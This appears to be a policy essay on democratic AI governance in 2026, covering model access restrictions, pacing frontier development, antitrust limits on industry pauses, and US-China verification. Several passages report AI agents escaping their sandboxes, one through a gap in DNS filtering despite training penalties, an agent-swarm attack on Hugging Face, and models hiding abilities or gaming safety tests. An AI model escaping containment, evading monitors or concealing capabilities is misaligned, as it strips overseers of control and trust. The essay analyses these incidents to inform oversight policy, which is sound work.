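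American politicians who call for domestic open models accept part of this argument. A bill in Congress would promote these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill could reduce dependence on China, but a criminal could remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, objects to open weights mainly because of such misuse, and its technical point is correct. The case for open weights is strongest for models whose most dangerous abilities are already widely available, since releasing another one adds little risk.

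### Sharing safety methods but not capabilities

A possible compromise is to share the knowledge that makes AI safer while keeping the most powerful models private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment. Rivals would then be less likely to lose control of their AI, and the public could check what its own government was doing. The proposal assumes that publishing this work gives away no strategic advantage, because alignment methods don't help anyone "win wars or build better products".

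That assumption is too strong. Training on human feedback makes models less likely to do harm, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that people wanted to use. An army may have a capable AI pilot that it won't deploy because the pilot sometimes ignores orders. If a rival published a fix, the army could deploy the pilot as a weapon.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability. It suggests removing the sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. The work it describes as mostly about alignment includes interpretability tools (which examine how a model works internally), tests, monitoring systems and the results of attempts to break safeguards. But a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making it safer, and a description of a successful jailbreak is useful to criminals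 until every affected company has fixed the flaw.

Even a small capability cost can matter. Suppose a democracy has a 70 percent chance of building AGI before an authoritarian rival. The democracy would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and the rival 30 percent. Sharing a safety method cuts the rival's figure to 20 percent. As in the earlier example, count a democratic success as 1, a loss of control as 0 and an authoritarian success as *a*:

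- keeping the method secret: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7*a* = 0.63 + 0.21*a*
- sharing it at no cost: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8*a* = 0.63 + 0.24*a*
- sharing it, if this lowers the democracy's chance of finishing first to 68 percent: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.8*a* = 0.612 + 0.256*a*

If sharing doesn't lower the chance of winning, it's better whenever *a* is above zero. If it lowers that chance by two percentage points, it's better only when *a* is above about 0.39. These numbers are invented, but they show why the proposal works best for methods that are separate from capability, such as a better way to detect that an agent has left its sandbox. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the rival sharing its own discoveries in return.

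Developers can sometimes disclose part of what they know. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published cryptographic fingerprints of unfixed flaws. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it had them on that date. Governments that aren't ready to release the results of a safety test could use the same technique to prove that they had run it.

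### Refusing customers by ownership

Companies also restrict access by nationality without a government order. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company can't get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to improve competing ones.

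The rule is easy to reverse and burdens everyone less than a ban on a whole country's citizens would. But ownership is a crude guide to danger. A harmless retailer with a Chinese parent loses access, while a company that is 49 percent Chinese-owned may keep it. The rule also can't stop people who lie about who they are, such as those behind the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blames for distillation. Honest customers are the most likely to leave, and many will probably switch to Chinese open-weight models.

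### Democracies without a frontier developer

Most democracies have no company that can build a frontier model, so an American lead leaves them dependent on decisions made in the United States. The EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from elsewhere, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). France's Mistral is the EU's most credible AI developer, but its models trail the American ones.

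The EU's answer is to build more of its own technology. Nine days before the June cut-off, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package that would need an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission hadn't settled where the money would come from. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". If AGI arrives within a few years, much of this capacity won't be ready in time.

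Smaller democracies could instead pool their resources. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. They could afford more together than alone, but they would have to agree on who used the chips first. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thinks Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies racing. Her approach makes sense for a hospital's paperwork but less sense for cyberdefence, where a slightly better attacker may find a flaw that the defender missed.

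Countries can also make themselves useful to American developers, as Britain did with AISI, whose testers have found problems in American models. But developers give AISI their models voluntarily. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting AISI test it first, reportedly the first time this had happened with a major model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called a British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage considered Anthropic's decision a loss for safety too, because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

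Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access recovered, but it had depended on a foreign government that changed its position twice in a few weeks.

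A law could make access less dependent on goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Companies might not sell in a small country that tried this alone, but the EU's large market would be harder to ignore. Some democracies also control things that American companies need, such as the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Threatening to withhold them would be risky for a country that relies on the United States for defence, but the machines give the Netherlands something to bargain with.

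In the short run, a sensible small country would probably keep an open-weight model ready for essential services and use American models where they're better. If there were another cut-off, it would lose some quality, but its hospitals and tax offices would keep working.

### Power and the means of harm

Wide access makes it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else, but it gives criminals and hostile states the same tools. Narrow access keeps the tools from many of them, but it leaves a few people with abilities nobody else can match, which could make a coup easier.

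Glasswing was a favourable case for narrow access because outsiders received much of the benefit. When a partner fixes a flaw in Firefox, every user is safer. But people who have a model that is unusually good at political strategy or AI research can keep the whole advantage for themselves. Biological weapons are the hardest case for wide access because a new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix, which developers can send out in days.

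A restriction should also be able to achieve its purpose before other models catch up. If an open-weight model will match a restricted one within five months, keeping the restricted model from an ally's power companies for six months protects nobody. A law could require developers and governments to publish their criteria for access, set a date for reviewing each restriction and let excluded organisations appeal. This would preserve most of the protection against misuse while giving whoever is in charge less discretion. The June order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and customers around the world lost access that night.

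## How democracies could set the pace of development

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing differs from restricting who can use a model, which doesn't affect how soon its developer builds a stronger one.

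### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

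The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone neutral checking that every company did so. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

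Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted companies to start slowing down, and proposed three steps that could overlap:

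1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify what the other side is doing.

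He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did.

Two things had changed his mind. AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly able to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timing is guesswork, but eight days after the essay appeared, another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment.

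In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called on companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no company paused. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" then, because developers couldn't have used the time well when models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show researchers how training goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

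This is a reasonable answer about alignment research, but a pause would also have given governments more time to legislate. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

It also does not fully explain why Amodei changed his mind during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. They still might, and his answer now is to slow American companies while using export controls to hold China back. He still rejects an outright pause.

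### Risk assessments and mandatory tests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation covering frontier companies: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A rule that covered only products would miss models like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

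The weakness is that each company would write its own assessment, and before training it can only predict what the model will be able to do. A company might also call a large new model an update to an old one, or decide that an embarrassing incident wasn't serious. Legislators could make this harder by defining "new model" and "serious incident" by things a regulator can check, such as the amount of compute used or any unauthorised access to an outside computer.

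Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows that Amodei already wanted this kind of power in June, two days before the government cut off foreign access to his models. In November he asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

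Without that process, an administration could use safety tests to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry plausible. A court that can see the test results and the reasons for a decision would be much more likely to catch such abuse.

Companies could also game the tests, for example by training a model on the published questions. Licensed private testers would have a conflict of interest if the companies chose and paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave excellent ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings.

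None of this could work until the government had competent testers of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a similar OpenAI framework, which it says "reads as a list of obligations" but depends on unstated prerequisites. A reliable test for loss of control might also not exist until long after the deadline a law sets for testing.

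### Evaluators inside companies

Unlike tests, which examine a model, embedded evaluators would check whether the company monitored its agents, secured its weights and followed its own policies. With "roughly employee-like access", they might have learned of the warnings at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

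Dave Karpf doubts the comparison with bank supervision (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. He also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He thinks an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, and one who earns the same will depend on people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

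The November proposal would solve part of this problem by making evaluators compulsory. It could solve more of it if companies paid a levy to a public agency, which would hire the evaluators, set their salaries and make them wait before taking jobs in the industry. Skilled people would still be scarce. METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, had only three investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

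### A speed limit on self-improvement

Companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved. The law could, for example, require a waiting period before a much more capable model helps improve future ones.

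He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a two-part commentary on the essay, that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. During Anthropic's wait, the new model can still do safety and security work.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 180 days. If its researchers must wait 90 days before using each one, they work with the previous model half the time. If the company speeds up to a new model every 30 days, the same wait keeps them three models behind. A fixed wait therefore slows research a little when progress is slow and a lot when it is fast, as a brake on self-improvement should. A 14-day wait is much weaker, because with a new model every 30 days, researchers would be only one model behind for a little under half the time.

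A regulator would have to determine when training ended, whether the new model was "significantly" more capable and what people used it for. The date is easy to check, but companies could evade the other two tests. A company could release many small improvements, none of them significant by itself, or describe capability research as safety research. Even an honest company would have trouble separating the two kinds of research because they overlap so much. Companies might also lend each other their newest models unless the law prohibited it.

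A California bill, SB 27, deals with some of these problems. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. From April 2027, the bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

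Because the waiting period starts at the last change to the weights, a company couldn't get around it by finishing a weak version early, waiting, and then improving it. But this rule might lead a company to postpone a small safety fix, because the fix would restart the waiting period.

### Limits on the whole industry

Amodei's remaining principle is a law moderating "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". In September he suggested that governments could either cap the compute that companies use for capabilities research or block models that reached a certain capability without matching improvements in safety and security. By November he preferred the second option, because companies could then go faster by making their models safer.

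A qualified agency would apply the thresholds. Parekh thinks that this role, combined with the power to block training, comes close to requiring a licence to train a frontier model, and he considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. He also notes that it would be easier on chipmakers than a cap on compute, which would directly reduce demand for their products.

SB 27 would cap the share of a large developer's compute that could go to frontier research. Compute is much easier to measure than capability, since data centres keep records of what their chips do. But a company might disguise research as work for customers, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. Because the cap applies to a share of compute, a company could also do more research by buying more chips.

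Thresholds avoid those problems but depend on judgments that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. A model may hide an ability during a test, and there is no accepted standard for how much alignment is enough for a given capability. An agency unsure of the answer would have to choose between blocking a model that might be safe and allowing one that might be unsafe, while several very rich companies argued for allowing it. Adding a compute cap as a backstop would leave less to the agency's judgment.

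Either limit would improve on voluntary restraint by making every American frontier company slow down together. In Gan's model of three competing companies, when only one becomes more cautious, its rivals do too, but by less.

### Why companies may be unable to agree among themselves

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why American competition law could make it illegal for companies to agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for a legislature to act.

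Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

Safety might not be a defense under antitrust law. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to concerns about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would have to take that chance. If it lost, it could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose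 not to.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect others to follow.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still lets one company's failed test restrict another company's output.
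- If they sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is highest.

Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also help. He is right not to want a general exemption for AI companies, because companies allowed to discuss how fast they all develop AI could easily go on to discuss prices or ways to keep out a new competitor.

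### The White House Accord

What the United States had by the end of 2026 was much weaker than Amodei's proposals. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the government's new name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that developers of frontier models should have:

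1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's measures are a sensible way to organise a company, and its use of outside auditors resembles part of Amodei's plan. But the accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

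The accord leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Critics of regulation can cite the accord as a reason not to pass a law, but a legislator could also use it as a draft, since six companies have already agreed that its controls are workable.

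### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). More details are available about the second pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The agent escaped even though the training process already penalised this kind of escape.

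OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models, along with internal uses that involved tools, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual. It decided not to restart the training run in question and said it might pause again as models improved. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

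The pause is evidence that a leading company can stop its most important work for 11 days, at short notice, and survive. It's weaker evidence about longer delays, which would cost far more. OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop, what counted as an adequate safeguard and when to start again. Under the November proposals, embedded evaluators would have seen the evidence and a government agency could have kept the pause in place.

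*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies earlier that month. The September pause covered only OpenAI.

Anthropic is delaying its next model for longer, by at least six weeks, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if they became too expensive.

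### Should the industry write its own limits?

Karpf accepts that Amodei probably means what he says, but objects that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't decide how to regulate it. He thinks Amodei supports rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone else adopt tests it already uses. Karpf would rather regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm.

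Karpf could say in September that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself, but that description is no longer fair. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. But a company can ask for binding rules and still have too much influence over what those rules require. Legislators could use Amodei's proposals while getting technical advice from people who neither work nor hope to work for a frontier company.

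Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He had already said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The Washington Examiner also complains in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Scientific American reports that some researchers were suspicious of Anthropic's June call for a pause option because it came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

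Anthropic does stand to gain from the plan, since it could afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new company trying to reach the frontier, and it would benefit from the stricter controls on China that Amodei wants. But companies trying to capture regulation usually ask for one weak national rule and protection from liability. Amodei instead wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The rules would also leave small developers alone.

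### Would slowing down help China?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by building the open-weight model everyone else uses or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of doing either. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He expects inspections and recalls to discourage American open-weight releases.

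Leavy is right that recall rules don't suit open weights. Legislators could still require tests before release, and since publication is permanent, there is a good case for being stricter with the most dangerous models. How much influence the United States would lose depends on where legislators set the threshold. Most of the companies using Qwen want something cheap and adaptable, which an American developer could offer without publishing a frontier model.

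Amodei's reply on superintelligence is to combine regulation at home with tighter limits on chip exports and remote computing, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. He supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. Whether that would be enough depends on the size of the lead. Parekh reports that Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of it. If the lead is closer to the three months that Raschka measured for open-weight models, the same delay would use up nearly all of it.

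A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, though, since companies could keep using older models for research and sell the new one immediately. Tighter controls might also add a few months to the lead. The objection is therefore weaker than it sounds against modest limits, but much stronger against a slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The United States probably couldn't slow down that much by itself and stay ahead.

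### The case for prohibition

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which describes them as a bipartisan coalition.

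If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a 90-day wait only postpones the disaster. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and doubts that careful management alone will make the risks acceptable.

Amodei's plan and a prohibition are more similar than they look. An agency that honestly applied Amodei's thresholds would have to block superintelligence until someone could show that it was safe, which might take a very long time. The two positions differ in who decides and what happens in cases of doubt. Amodei's plan would have an agency judge one model at a time while companies pressed it for approval, whereas a prohibition would keep the work illegal until there was broad agreement.

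Prohibiting superintelligence is also difficult, because someone has to draw the line between it and ordinary AI before anyone has built it. Companies could approach that line in small steps, each looking much like the last. A country could sensibly adopt pacing now while it works out how to define and enforce a ban.

Some people aren't yet convinced that even pacing AI development is justified. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that AI is moving rapidly towards fully automated AI research but are less certain how much this would speed up progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with several colleagues, proposes measures meant to be worthwhile either way.

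### What voters have said

In the November 2026 US midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and governors who had campaigned for tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

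It is harder to tell what voters wanted done, because they were choosing candidates, not a speed for AI development. Someone who voted against data centres may have been worried about electricity bills, noise or jobs. Amodei thinks opposition to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties. The Statement on Superintelligence did address development directly, but its signatories chose to sign it, so they can't be treated as representative of the whole public.

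A useful poll would state the trade-off in the question. It could ask whether people would accept a two-year delay in new medical treatments to allow more safety research, and whether they would still accept it if China didn't slow down. Many people might support slower AI development in general but say no to one of these questions.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation and thinks Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override him. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate.

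States can pass AI laws without the president's signature. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters, could pass SB 27 by itself. But Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, so California might have to defend its limit on the pace of development in court before the limit slowed any company.

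## Whether democracies can reach agreements with China

American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so Amodei's plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. An agreement would have to specify which activity it limits, give each side a good chance of catching a breach in time to respond, and leave both better off complying than cheating.

Governments could limit the number of AI chips, the size of training runs, the use of AI in AI research, or particular applications such as autonomous weapons. Chips and training runs are the easiest to measure, but they are only a rough guide to capability. The use of AI in AI research is closer to what worries Amodei, but much harder to see from outside.

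The choice between a ceiling on capability and a limit on speed also affects who gains. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries stop at the present American level, China reaches it in about six months and the lead disappears. If both halve their speed instead, China needs a year to reach that level, so the lead doubles to a year. The United States therefore has reason to refuse a ceiling at that level, and China to refuse the speed limit. A ceiling well above both countries' present levels might suit both, but it would let them race a good deal further before they had to stop.

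Whether a government complies depends on what it could gain by cheating. Suppose it gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if its rival catches it, perhaps because the rival starts racing again. It then gains on average from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If *G* rises to 100, because the government expects a decisive advantage, the chance has to be above 83 percent. An agreement is therefore hardest to enforce between governments that think AI will decide who dominates the world. It's much easier to enforce between governments that fear losing control of what they build, as in the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

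### How inspectors could check

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Roughly how much compute a country has | Smuggled and undeclared chips, and what people use the chips for | Suppliers, buyers and locations |
| Watching power use | That a large data centre exists and is running | Small sites, and whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Little that satellites can't already see |
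| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Undeclared sites, and most of what the software is doing | Layout, security and perhaps military customers |
| Monitoring training runs | How much compute went into a declared model | Runs on undeclared computers | Training methods and data, unless a sealed system does the checking |
| Embedded evaluators | What researchers are working on, including how they use AI | Work that the company hides from them | Nearly everything, including unpublished algorithms |

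Enforcing a limit on training runs would require a nearly complete count of chips. Suppose the two countries ban runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If a country has 2 million such chips and inspectors account for 98 percent of them, the other 40,000 could finish a forbidden run in about ten weeks.

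Those 40,000 chips would need about 55 megawatts of power, which analysts might notice at a single site. If the chips were spread over 50 sites, each site would use about as much power as a large hospital. Training a model across distant sites is slower and harder, which helps inspectors somewhat, but they couldn't rely on power use alone.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs at declared sites. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later have to hand over a record of training that explained the fingerprints, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they got the same weights. This could catch a developer that lied about the size of a run, but not one that used chips the inspectors didn't know about, so the method depends on the chip count.

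Only embedded evaluators could do much to verify compliance with a limit on recursive self-improvement, because the limit concerns how people work. They would also be well placed to spy. Washington is very unlikely to let Chinese officials sit beside OpenAI's researchers, or Beijing to let American officials into DeepSeek. Both governments might accept inspectors from neutral countries who reported only whether a company had complied.

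China has two further reasons to dislike inspection. A full list of its data centres would also be a list of targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. An honest count of its chips would include smuggled American ones, and could help American prosecutors find the smugglers. Beijing would probably want an amnesty before it declared those chips.

### What a missile treaty could verify

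The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is evidence that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them, and the other side's inspectors checked the lists and watched the destruction. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

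The most awkward site was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived nearby and checked what left the factory, eventually with an X-ray machine. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

The method at Votkinsk worked because a missile is big and has to leave the factory. Nothing visible leaves a data centre when a training run ends. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and the same chips may have been used to answer customers' questions the day before. The treaty also completely banned the missiles it covered, so finding a single one would prove a breach. An AI agreement would probably allow most training and ban only the largest runs, so inspectors would have to measure the size of training runs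 as well as detect them.

A more serious difference is that a country could gain much more by cheating on an AGI agreement. Both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons under the INF Treaty, so a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed much. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner thinks, a country could gain a decisive advantage from one hidden project.

Chips are more like missiles than AI models are, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones. An agreement modelled on the INF Treaty would therefore start with chip factories and large data centres. Such an agreement might not last for ever. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

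### The September summit

Washington and Beijing agreed to something far more modest in 2026. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House listed the outcomes in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the passage on AI, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Again, "Super Intelligence" covers AI in general.

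The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "superintelligence", but China's announcements don't use it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside the one from China's State Council, which calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". These differences don't matter much while the governments are only talking, but in a binding agreement, a limit on "superintelligence" could cover every chatbot or only systems that nobody has built.

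The leaders also described their aims differently. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. According to the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on AI. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

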